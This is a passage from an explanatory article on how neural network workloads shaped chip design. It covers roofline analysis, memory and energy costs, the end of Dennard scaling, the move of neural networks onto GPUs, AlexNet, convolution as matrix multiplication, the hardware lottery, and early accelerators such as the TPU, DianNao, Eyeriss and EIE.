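# How Deep Learning Has Shaped Computer Hardware, from GPUs to New Devices

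## What neural networks need from a chip, and how transistor scaling slowed

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called a neural network learns a task, such as recognizing a face or continuing a sentence, from examples rather than hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of stored numbers, until the outputs match the examples closely enough. Modern image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use deep learning. It takes an enormous amount of computing, most of which is multiplying matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers.

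Around 2009, researchers began moving neural networks from ordinary processors (CPUs) to graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally built to draw video game graphics. Manufacturers have since redesigned GPUs around neural networks, and several companies sell chips made almost exclusively for them. Neural network computation is regular enough to suit specialized circuits. Chip designers were willing to try such circuits because ordinary processors had stopped getting much faster with each generation a few years before this workload arrived.

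### A layer is a matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers. In the basic kind, the computer calculates each output by multiplying every input by a weight, adding up the results, and applying a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, weights. If the inputs form a vector x and the weights a matrix W, the weighted sums are the product Wx. The computer usually processes many input vectors at once, in a batch. These vectors form the columns of a matrix X, and the weighted sums become Y = WX. In the example layer, each weighted sum takes roughly 8,192 operations, and the nonlinear function adds about one more per output.

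Using a finished network, called inference, takes one such multiplication per layer, while training takes three. After the forward pass, the computer measures the error of the final output and works backward through the layers. At each layer it starts with a matrix G, which records how the error would change with each entry of Y. The product GXᵀ gives the correction for the weights, and the product WᵀG carries the error back to the previous layer. Each requires as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication. The computer must also keep X from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches that layer, and store running statistics for every weight (the "optimizer state"), so training takes far more memory than inference for the same network.

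Training and inference also have different measures of success. In their survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) note that the main concerns in training are total time and spreading work over many chips, whereas inference has to answer each user quickly while serving many of them. Matrix multiplication remains central to both, they write, but data movement increasingly determines how efficiently the whole system runs.

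### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

A chip can multiply numbers only after they reach its arithmetic circuits. Its speed on a program therefore depends on how many operations it can do per second, how many bytes per second its memory can deliver, and the program's arithmetic intensity. Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations the program does for each byte moved between the chip and its main memory.

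Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put these together in a model that chip designers still use:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the formula gives a line that slopes upward and then turns flat, like the edge of a roof. Programs under the slope are memory-bound, or limited by memory bandwidth, while those under the flat part are compute-bound, or limited by arithmetic speed. The two parts meet at an intensity equal to peak speed divided by bandwidth, which is the lowest intensity at which the chip can run at full speed. The model gives an upper bound, and badly written software can run well below it.

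Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations, because each of the n² entries in the product needs n multiplications and n additions. The chip must read two matrices and write one, which moves at least 6n² bytes if the numbers are 16-bit. The arithmetic intensity, or operations per byte, is therefore at most n/3, which is about 1,365 when n = 4,096. Multiplying the same matrix by a single vector takes only 2n² operations, but the chip must still read the entire matrix, which is 2n² bytes, so the intensity falls to about 1.

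For comparison, NVIDIA lists its 2026 data-center GPU, Rubin, at 4 petaFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic (4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) and 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. That is about 208 operations per byte.

| On a chip with these figures | Matrix × matrix | Matrix × vector |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 137 billion | 34 million |
| Bytes moved | 101 million | 34 million |
| Operations per byte | 1,365 | 1 |
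| Time for the arithmetic | 34 microseconds | 0.008 microseconds |
| Time for the memory traffic | 5 microseconds | 1.7 microseconds |

The matrix product is compute-bound by a wide margin. In the vector case, the arithmetic circuits are busy less than half a percent of the time, so doubling their number would not make it faster. Memory bandwidth is also harder for manufacturers to raise than arithmetic speed. Nvidia announced Rubin in January 2026 with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. By November it had lowered the official figure to 19.2 without changing the arithmetic speed, according to the Hungarian news site PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. That moved the corner of the roofline from about 182 operations per byte to 208, so programs have to reuse each byte about 15% more to keep the chip busy.

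The usual remedy is a larger batch. If the chip reads the weights once for b input vectors, the intensity is b/(1 + 2b/n), which for this layer passes 208 at about 230 vectors. Google's slide deck *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* recommends large batches because weights take a long time to load from memory, and a large batch spreads that time over many examples. Training has plenty of examples to fill a batch, but in inference the batch consists of requests from different users, and waiting to collect enough of them delays each answer.

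Both situations arise when a language model handles a single request. In the prefill stage, the model reads the prompt and can process all the words together, as a matrix. In the decode stage, it writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, so for a single user the multiplications are matrix by vector. Xu and colleagues therefore classify prefill as compute-bound and decode as memory-bound.

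Rubin's figure of 208 operations per byte comes almost entirely from circuits that Nvidia added for multiplying matrices of numbers shorter than 64 bits. The ratio has also risen somewhat for 64-bit arithmetic. The two-core AMD Opteron system that Williams and colleagues modeled could do 17.6 billion 64-bit operations per second on 15 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, or about one operation per byte. Its four-core successor could do four times as many operations per second with the same memory channels, which raised the ratio to 4.4. At 64 bits, Nvidia lists Rubin at 33 teraFLOPS, or only 1.7 operations per byte.

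### The memory hierarchy

The figure of 1,365 operations per byte holds only if every matrix entry crosses from main memory to the chip just once, although it takes part in 4,096 multiplications. Without any reuse, each multiplication and addition would require fetching two numbers, or four bytes, for an intensity of half an operation per byte. The chip therefore has to keep numbers close by between uses, and it does so in several kinds of memory, each larger and slower than the one before.

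Registers sit beside the arithmetic circuits and hold the numbers for the current instruction. Next comes SRAM (static random-access memory), which shares the chip with the processor and typically uses six transistors per bit. SRAM is fast and holds its data as long as the power is on, but it takes so much area that a chip has room for megabytes of it, not gigabytes. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) stores each bit as charge on a capacitor behind one transistor, and is far denser and cheaper than SRAM. The charge leaks away, so the memory must keep rewriting it. Manufacturers make DRAM on separate chips, using a different process.

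High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of DRAM chips that sits right beside the processor, where there is room for thousands of short connections instead of the few hundred that fit on a circuit board. A Rubin package holds eight stacks with a total of 288 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.

Flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, keeps its contents without power and costs much less per bit than DRAM, but it is slower. *LLM in a flash* (2023), a study of running language models on devices with little DRAM, points out that a naive program may have to reload the whole model from flash for each pass through the network. That can take seconds even for a compressed model, and it uses more energy than a transfer from DRAM. The memory maker SanDisk has proposed raising flash's bandwidth by stacking it the way HBM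 stacks DRAM. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) discusses stacked flash as a possible memory for inference.

Software uses the memory hierarchy by cutting matrices into square tiles small enough for SRAM. If the tiles measure t by t, the chip loads one from each matrix (4t² bytes), performs 2t³ operations on them, and keeps the running sums on the chip. The intensity is then t/2 operations per byte. Reaching 208 operations per byte requires tiles of about 417 by 417, or roughly 350 kilobytes each, which a large chip can easily hold. Tiling can't raise the intensity of a matrix-vector product in this way, because each weight is used in only one multiplication.

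### The energy cost of moving a number

Fetching data takes energy as well as time. The standard energy figures come from a lecture by Mark Horowitz of Stanford University (Horowitz, 2014) and are for chips of the 45-nanometer generation. An 8-bit addition took 0.03 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), and a 16-bit floating-point multiplication took about 1.1 pJ. Reading 64 bits from a small SRAM cache took about 10 pJ, and reading them from DRAM took 1,300 to 2,600 pJ. Reading a single 16-bit number from DRAM therefore used roughly as much energy as 300 to 600 multiplications.

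Later figures are lower throughout. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical costs for recent chips, mostly per bit. For a 16-bit number they come to the following:

| Step | Energy | Relative to one operation |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 0.15 pJ | 1 |
| Moving the number across the chip | 9.6 pJ | 64 |
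| Reading the number from DRAM | 80 pJ | about 530 |

Ho and colleagues present their numbers as illustrative, since they vary with hardware and task, and the two sets of figures do not measure exactly the same things. Still, the ratio of the energy used by a DRAM access to that used by an operation is about the same as in 2014. The later figures give 21 millijoules for the arithmetic of the full matrix product in the worked example and 4 millijoules for its memory traffic. For the matrix-vector product, the arithmetic takes 0.005 millijoules and the memory traffic takes 1.3 millijoules, more than 250 times as much.

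The parts of a chip have improved at different rates. In 2021 Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google updated Horowitz's figures from the 45-nanometer to the 7-nanometer generation. The average gain was 2.6 times, according to a summary of their paper by the design-software company Cadence. SRAM access improved by only 1.3 to 2.4 times, while DRAM access improved by 6.3 times, largely because of the move to HBM. Multipliers improved by 2.1 to 3.2 times and wires by less than 2, according to kevins981's reading notes on the same paper, *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021).

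Wires lag because of the energy needed to charge them. Sending a bit takes ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. Capacitance depends mainly on length. Ho and colleagues estimate about 2 picofarads per centimeter and report that this figure has barely changed in one or two decades. At 0.65 volts, sending a bit over a centimeter of wire therefore takes about 0.4 pJ, however small the transistors at either end become. The distance across a large chip also stays the same as multipliers shrink with each generation.

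### Moore's Law and Dennard scaling

Manufacturers print many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it into rectangles called dies. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern through a plate called a reticle and can expose only about 800 square millimeters at a time. A single die cannot be larger than this area, which is called the reticle limit. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as "45 nanometers" or "7 nanometers". These names once matched a measurable feature of the transistor, but nothing on a 7-nanometer chip now needs to measure 7 nanometers.

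Moore's Law is Gordon Moore's observation, first made in 1965, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. It concerns only this number, which is still rising, though more slowly. Nvidia's H100 GPU of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on one die. Rubin has 336 billion, according to Mujtaba (2026) in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*. Part of that increase comes from using more silicon, since a Rubin package contains two dies at the reticle limit, as Lockwood notes in an online reference on the chip. Each die has at most 168 billion transistors, about twice as many as the H100 after four years, whereas doubling every two years would have given four times as many.

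Dennard scaling is a separate rule about power, and its end did more to change chip design. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set it out in 1974. It describes what happens to a transistor's power use when engineers shrink all its dimensions and lower its voltage by the same factor k, which is about 1.4 in a typical generation.

- Capacitance falls by k and voltage by k, so the energy of one switching event, which is proportional to CV², falls by k³.
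- The transistor switches k times faster, so its power, energy times frequency, falls by k².
- The same area now holds k² as many transistors.

The last two effects cancel, so power per square millimeter stays constant. With every generation, a chip of the same size had twice as many transistors, ran 40% faster and got no hotter. In the 1990s, clock speeds rose from about 33 megahertz to 1 gigahertz. Existing programs ran faster without modification, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) argues that programmers had little reason to think about hardware.

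The rule failed around 2005 because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off. To stay fast at a lower supply voltage, it must also turn on at a lower voltage, and lowering that threshold by roughly a tenth of a volt multiplies the leakage by about ten. The insulating layers had also become thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage power rose from about 0.01% of switching power in the 1-micrometer generation to roughly 10% by the 100-nanometer one. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would soon dominate, but engineers stopped lowering the voltage and found better insulators, which helped prevent this.

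With the voltage fixed, the energy per switching event falls only by a factor of k, while the number of transistors per area still grows by k². At an unchanged clock speed, the chip produces about 40% more heat per square millimeter in each generation. If the clock speed also rises by k, the heat per square millimeter doubles. Cooling could not keep up, so clock speeds stalled. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004 and canceled a 4-gigahertz version the same year. Slides by Borkar (2013) project that from the 45-nanometer to the 5-nanometer generation, transistor density grows by a factor of 1.75 to 2 at each step, while frequency and voltage stay almost flat. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, slower than the Opteron in the roofline paper.

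### Why specialized chips became attractive

After 2005, manufacturers could fit more transistors on a chip every two years but could not run them any faster. They first used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, which speeds up a program only if its work can be divided among them. Heat still limited how many transistors could run at once, and engineers began to speak of "dark silicon", the part of a chip that must stay switched off at any moment to stay within the power budget.

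Under a fixed power budget, speed equals power divided by energy per operation, so a faster chip has to use less energy on each operation. Borkar's slides give the example of a US defense research program that aimed for 20 pJ per operation, at which 10¹⁸ operations per second would draw 20 megawatts. At the same energy per operation, Rubin's 4 petaFLOPS would draw 80 kilowatts. In 2014 Horowitz concluded that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, and that further progress would require specialized computing engines designed with the help of people who knew the applications. In 2020 John Hennessy, a pioneer of processor design, told an industry audience that such domain-specific architectures were the "only path left" on the hardware side. His slides define them as designs that do just a few tasks, but do them extremely well.

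Specialization saves energy because a general-purpose processor spends most of its energy on things other than arithmetic. In Horowitz's figures a complete CPU instruction took about 70 pJ, nearly all of it for fetching the instruction, decoding it and reading registers. The addition inside it took a tenth of a picojoule or less. A circuit that performs thousands of multiplications for each instruction divides that overhead by thousands. Some overhead survives even in a GPU. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it completes per clock cycle and got about 148,000 transistors per operation. If only a third of them serve that purpose, the figure is still about ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier takes. (The physical minimum energy for an operation is lower again, by their estimate around two hundred times below the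 chips of 2023.)

Anton, a specialized machine from 2008 for simulating the motion of molecules, was 500 times faster at its task than the commodity hardware of the day, according to Yazdanbakhsh. But efficient arithmetic is of limited use to a program that keeps fetching data from memory. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) shows this with measurements of energy against chip area. In most CPU applications, the memory system dissipates more energy than the processor, so an accelerator cannot reduce the energy per operation below what the memory accesses use. The large gains come in programs that leave DRAM idle most of the time, and this requires co-design, in which engineers choose the algorithm and the hardware together.

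Multiplying large matrices is one of the few important computations that qualify, because it takes a thousand or more operations per byte. But a special chip also has to earn back its design cost, and in 2005 no market for neural networks was large enough to cover it. The video game market was, and it had already paid for processors that did large amounts of arithmetic in parallel.

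## 2004 to 2014: neural networks move onto graphics processors

To draw one frame of a video game, a computer calculates the colors of about a million pixels, running the same short program for most of them. Each pixel's calculation is independent of the others, so a GPU can process many at once. A neural network layer similarly consists of thousands of weighted sums that a computer can calculate independently and by the same steps. A few researchers began to exploit this similarity around 2004, when graphics cards had become programmable enough for them to try.

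### How a GPU runs thousands of threads

Designers build CPUs to finish one sequence of instructions as early as possible, and they use much of the chip's area for large caches and for circuits that predict which instruction comes next. A GPU takes longer on each sequence, or thread, but runs thousands of them at once. The GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card that Nvidia released in 2008, has 240 small arithmetic units in 30 groups of eight. Each group, which Nvidia calls a multiprocessor, has 16 kilobytes of fast memory that its threads share.

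The programmer writes a single function, called a kernel, and every thread runs it on a different piece of the data. The hardware groups threads into "warps" of 32 that execute the same instruction in lockstep, so the chip fetches and decodes one instruction and gets 32 results. Branches can slow a warp down. If ten threads take one side of an if-statement and 22 take the other, the warp runs the two sides in turn, and the threads that took one side sit idle while the other side runs.

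A read from the card's main memory takes several hundred clock cycles. While one warp waits for its data, the multiprocessor switches to another. On the GTX 280, each multiprocessor keeps up to 32 warps ready with all their registers in place, so switching takes no time. Its eight units need four cycles to run one instruction for a whole warp. If each warp has four arithmetic instructions to run between memory reads, the other 31 warps supply 31 × 4 × 4 = 496 cycles of work, roughly enough to cover the delay. Doing this across the chip takes about 30,000 threads, so a small problem leaves much of a GPU idle. Switching warps does not increase memory bandwidth, so a program with low arithmetic intensity remains memory-bound.

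Matrix multiplication fits this design well. Each entry of the product can have its own thread, and all the threads run the same loop without branches. Neighboring threads read neighboring addresses, so the memory system can combine their reads into a few wide transfers. A group of threads can also load a tile of each matrix into shared memory and use it many times. Other machine learning methods fit less well. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) kept neural networks but ruled out support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbor search and boosting, because those methods access memory too often.

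### From pixel programs to CUDA

Early experimenters had to express their arithmetic as graphics operations. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to run a small network that finds text in images. The network examined an 11 × 11 window around each pixel and had 30 neurons in each hidden layer. They stored the weights and inputs as textures, the images that games wrap around objects, and had the card draw a rectangle that filled the screen. For the pixel in row i and column j, the card multiplied row i of the weights by column j of the inputs, so the pixel's "color" was one entry of the matrix product. The system ran about 20 times faster than on a CPU, although creating the textures took nearly nine tenths of the GPU's time. The experiment did not include training the network.

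Steinkraus and colleagues trained a two-layer network to recognize handwritten digits. With 1,000 hidden neurons, an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained it 3.3 times faster than their basic program did on a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4. But Intel's tuned math library made training on the same Pentium 2.2 times faster, so the GPU was only about 1.5 times faster than the tuned CPU code. With 200 hidden neurons, the tuned CPU code was faster than the GPU. An ATI card with 24-bit arithmetic was faster than the Nvidia card, but the network trained on it made about twice as many errors, because training adds up many small weight corrections and 24 bits were too few to hold them.

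A year later Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, extended the pixel method to convolutional networks, the kind most used for images. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) called the speed-ups of these first attempts "relatively modest".

Nvidia released the first version of CUDA in 2007. Until then, a pixel program could write only to its own pixel and could not exchange data with the others, so adding up a row of numbers took several passes. Training the two-layer network of 2005 took about twenty pixel programs. With CUDA, programmers could write kernels in a language close to C. Threads could read and write any address in the card's memory, pass data to each other through shared memory, and wait at a barrier until the others caught up. In the code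 that Cireşan and colleagues published for distorting training images, a block of 210 threads copies a 21 × 21 filter and a patch of random displacements into shared memory. Once all the threads finish copying, they compute their sums from the copies.

Preparing the data could still take longer than the arithmetic. In *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP*, Jang, Park and Jung (2008) returned to text detection, this time using CUDA and several CPU cores to help supply the GPU with data. Their program ran about 15 times faster than a CPU alone and four times faster than CUDA without the extra cores.

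The networks then became much larger. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabeled data one layer at a time. For large models, a GTX 280 GPU was up to 70 times faster than a dual-core CPU, and the training time for a network with 100 million weights fell from several weeks to about a day. Speed-ups from different years are hard to compare because each depends on how well the authors tuned the CPU program.

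Cireşan and colleagues used the GTX 280 to test whether old methods needed only more computing power. They trained plain networks of fully connected layers, with up to 12.1 million weights, by ordinary backpropagation, the backward pass that computes the weight corrections. The card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than the CPU. Their best network misread 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method, which was more complicated. Training it took 114.5 hours. At the CPU's speed, it would have taken more than six months, which explains why nobody had tried it. They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

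### AlexNet and its two graphics cards

Recognizing handwritten digits is an easy test compared with the ImageNet challenge, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from 1.2 million labeled examples. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winning entry of 2012, which became known as AlexNet. The network had 60 million weights and eight layers. The first five were convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, and the last three were fully connected.

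The hardware affected the network's structure. A GeForce GTX 580 had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so each of two cards held half of the filters in each convolutional layer. The cards could read each other's memory directly, but frequent exchanges would have slowed training, so filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers took input only from their own card. Only the third layer and the fully connected layers combined both halves. A smaller network that fit on one card, with half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers, had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher and took slightly longer to train. The split also affected what the first-layer filters learned. In every run, those on one card came to respond mostly to color, while those on the other were mostly insensitive to it.

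They also replaced the usual smooth function at each neuron with max(0, x), because a small test network learned six times faster with it. A CPU prepared altered copies of the training images while the GPUs worked on the previous batch.

Training took five to six days. The entry's five best guesses were all wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, a measure called top-5 error, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network would also have won, with an error of 18.2%. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to spend on training, and that results would improve simply by waiting for faster GPUs and larger datasets.

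### Turning a convolution into a matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in such a network is in its convolutions. At each position, the computer multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels under them and adds up the products. Take a 3 × 3 image and a 2 × 2 filter:

```
a b c        w x
d e f        y z
g h i
```

The filter fits in four positions. At the top left, the output is wa + xb + yd + ze. To get all four outputs from one matrix product, the program writes the filter as a row and copies the pixels under each position into a column:

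```
              a b d e
[w x y z]  ×  b c e f
              d e g h
              e f h i
```

A second filter adds another row to the left matrix, and a second image adds four more columns to the right matrix. For an image with three color channels, each filter row and each pixel column grows from four numbers to 12. In general, with K filters of R × S weights, C channels, N images and P × Q filter positions, the program multiplies a K × CRS matrix by a CRS × NPQ matrix. Chellapilla and colleagues used this method in 2006. According to the documentation of Caffe, a deep learning framework from Berkeley, its developers arrived at the same idea independently.

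The drawback is that the matrix repeats pixels. Pixel e appears four times in the example, and with a 9 × 9 filter most pixels appear 81 times. One of the test layers in *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) takes 128 images, each with 96 channels of 64 × 64 pixels, and applies 128 filters of 9 × 9. In 32-bit numbers the input takes 0.2 gigabytes, but the expanded matrix takes 12.5 gigabytes, almost all the memory of the Tesla K40 card used in the tests. Writing that matrix to memory and reading it back would reduce the arithmetic intensity from about 1,900 operations per byte to about 31.

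Nvidia's cuDNN library avoids this by never storing the expanded matrix. Its kernel works on small tiles, as in an ordinary matrix multiplication. It calculates which pixels each tile needs and copies them from the original image into on-chip memory while the arithmetic units process the previous tile. The extra address calculations involve many divisions, which the kernel replaces with faster multiplications and shifts.

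Caffe trained a standard network 1.36 times as fast with cuDNN. The library was 0.8 to 2.25 times as fast as cuda-convnet2, the successor to Krizhevsky's code, with the advantage at small batch sizes. It reached only 23% to 35% of the K40's peak speed. On the newer GTX 980 it reached 30% to 51%, and users did not have to retune their programs for the new card. This portability probably mattered more than the speed. Chetlur and colleagues point out that a researcher could now train a standard convolutional network without writing parallel code.

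### The hardware lottery

Researchers whose networks used an operation outside the library had no such help. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues more generally that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. Backpropagation and convolutional layers both existed by 1989, but CPUs handled large matrix products badly, and most of the specialized AI computers of the time were designed for logic programming. GPUs, which were developed for video games, later happened to suit neural networks. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. By Hooker's account, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, solved the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

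Hooker expects the problem to get worse. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers optimize for methods that already have customers. This makes other methods relatively more expensive to try.

The essay's modern example is the capsule network, in which small groups of neurons pass on vectors or matrices instead of single numbers to represent an object's orientation as well as its presence. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, found that capsule layers ran reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on GPUs and on Google's neural network chips. The libraries had no kernel for them, and tools that generate kernels automatically were not yet good enough. After an hour's search, one tool's kernel for an ordinary convolution still fell short by a factor of eight. The best option was to assemble the layer from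 existing operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

Capsule networks are a weak example of a good idea held back by hardware. Their layers consist largely of small matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do, so much of the obstacle was software. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018) generated custom kernels for parts of a capsule network and trained it 2.2 times faster. It is also unclear whether capsule networks were better than convolutional networks. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) compared the two designs and rejected the common belief that capsule networks are more robust.

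Arguably, matrix multiplication also became dominant because of its own advantages, rather than because existing hardware favored it. AlexNet's graphics cards had no special circuits for it, and Nvidia added such circuits, called Tensor Cores, only in 2017, when neural networks were already a large market. CPU designers had paid it little attention. *GEMM the new Gem*, by Ma, Hanindhito and colleagues, reports that the SPEC benchmark suite of 1989 included a matrix multiplication among its ten programs but dropped it within two or three years because the scores depended too much on the compiler. Matrix multiplication also has high arithmetic intensity, meaning that it does many calculations for each byte of data moved, which is an advantage on any machine where moving data takes a lot of time or energy.

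But the hardware did favor some methods over others. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues ruled out several methods because of how they used memory, before comparing their accuracy on a GPU. AlexNet won a contest that was open to any method, but it used days of GPU time, which a method with irregular memory access could not have used as well. It seems to have been luck that neural networks got cheap hardware when they did, but people kept using them because they were accurate.

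Lock-in is a more serious concern for the years after 2014, when manufacturers began designing chips around the method that had become dominant. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025), both at Google DeepMind, raise this concern in *All in on MatMul*, a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects. They grant that matrix hardware made deep learning possible, and that improvements add up faster when everyone uses the same kind of machine. But they object that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence reduces to matrix multiplication, while chips and algorithms keep reinforcing each other's dominance. They estimate that k-d trees, a data structure for finding similar items, brought a speed-up similar to the 30,000-fold gain from hardware between the 1980s and 2020. This example shows how much a better algorithm can achieve, but it doesn't show that one exists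 for today's language models.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg would keep the specialized chips but make them more programmable, as Nvidia did when it opened its graphics processors to general computing. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language research, says that researchers can influence hardware too. If they write algorithms that use features few chips yet have, such as support for networks in which most weights are zero, they help create a market for chips with those features.

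## 2013 to 2017: the first chips designed for neural networks

Sales of a new chip have to cover the cost of designing it, so building one for a single kind of computation makes sense only if that computation is common and will stay much the same. Around 2013, two groups concluded that neural networks met both conditions.

The first group worked in China and France. In *DianNao*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2014) pointed out that applications from speech recognition to robotics were turning to machine learning, and that a few types of neural network had become the best method for many of these tasks. A chip designed for those few types could be efficient and still serve many applications. Their chip did not support training because they considered the market for it small.

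The second group was at Google, which had discussed special hardware for its data centers since 2006. Its engineers had repeatedly concluded that the few programs that would benefit could run almost for free on spare capacity. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), they changed their minds in 2013, when they projected that Google would have to double its data centers to run speech recognition networks if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The team's slide deck, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, gives a higher estimate of two to three times the whole fleet if only CPUs did the work. Google bought GPUs for training and urgently started building its own inference chip, which was meant to offer ten times as much performance for the money as a GPU.

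### DianNao: separate buffers

Designers of most earlier accelerators concentrated on arithmetic. Some reported that their accelerators used 500 to almost 1,000 times less energy than a processor, but they did not count the energy used by main memory. Chen and colleagues did count it, and they designed DianNao around its memory traffic.

DianNao has 256 multipliers for 16-bit numbers. In each clock cycle, they calculate how much each of 16 inputs contributes to each of 16 outputs. This requires 512 bytes of weights but only 32 bytes of inputs. An ordinary cache delivers data in lines of one fixed width, so wide lines would waste energy when reading inputs, and narrow lines would take too long to deliver the weights. DianNao instead has separate buffers for inputs, weights and outputs. Each has a suitable width and its own circuit for exchanging data with main memory while the multipliers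 are working.

The buffers hold only 36 kilobytes in total, so the chip processes a large layer in pieces. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 256 outputs, it loads 1,024 inputs and uses them for the first 16 outputs, then for the next 16, and so on. The unfinished sums stay in the output buffer until the next 1,024 inputs arrive, so the chip doesn't have to write them to main memory and read them back.

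Chen and colleagues simulated DianNao but did not manufacture it. They also completed a 65-nanometer layout, which gave its area (3 square millimeters) and power. On ten layers from published networks, DianNao was on average 118 times faster than a simulated 2-gigahertz processor core with vector instructions and used 21 times less energy. DianNao's lead was larger because the core had no circuit for fetching data in advance. When the researchers set the energy of main memory to zero for both machines, DianNao's energy advantage grew more than tenfold. Main memory accounted for most of DianNao's energy use, so more efficient multipliers would have saved little.

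### Eyeriss: choosing which data stay in place

Eyeriss, a 2016 design from MIT, is a grid of small processing elements, each with its own multiplier and registers. The order in which data move through the grid is called its dataflow. *Co-Design of Deep Neural Nets and Neural Net Accelerators* (2018) notes that Eyeriss's designers introduced a widely used way of classifying accelerators by the kind of data each element keeps in its registers.

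- **Weight stationary:** each element keeps a weight and applies it to many inputs, which saves reading the weights again.
- **Output stationary:** each element keeps the running sum for one output until it is complete. In ShiDianNao, a successor to DianNao for cameras, an 8 × 8 grid computes 64 output pixels, and every element receives the same weight in each cycle.
- **No local reuse:** the elements keep nothing, and the chip has a larger shared buffer instead, because small register files take more area per bit.
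- **Row stationary:** each element keeps one row of a filter and slides it along one row of the image. This is the dataflow of Eyeriss.

Row stationary is easiest to see with a 3 × 3 filter and a 5 × 5 image, which give a 3 × 3 output. Nine elements divide the work as follows:

| | For output row 1 | For output row 2 | For output row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter row 1 | image row 1 | image row 2 | image row 3 |
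| Filter row 2 | image row 2 | image row 3 | image row 4 |
| Filter row 3 | image row 3 | image row 4 | image row 5 |

All elements in a row of the grid use the same filter row, so one read from the shared buffer supplies three of them. Elements along a diagonal use the same image row. Adding the results in each column gives a complete output row, and the partial sums only have to move to a neighboring element. The grid reuses weights, pixels and partial sums at once, whereas the other dataflows mainly reuse one of these.

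*Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016) gives the resulting energy advantage over other dataflows as 1.4 to 2.5 times, based on an energy model. MIT built the chip, Eyeriss, and measured it running AlexNet's convolutional layers at about 35 images per second on 278 milliwatts. Eyeriss also saves power by skipping multiplications when an input is zero.

### EIE: compressed weights in SRAM

A convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in an image, but a fully connected layer uses each weight only once per input vector. No dataflow can therefore avoid reading all of a fully connected layer's weights for each vector. Processing inputs in batches would let the chip reuse each weight, but a self-driving car that has to recognize a pedestrian cannot wait for a batch to fill. In *EIE*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2016) compressed the weights enough to fit in SRAM, which takes less than a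 hundredth as much energy to read as DRAM.

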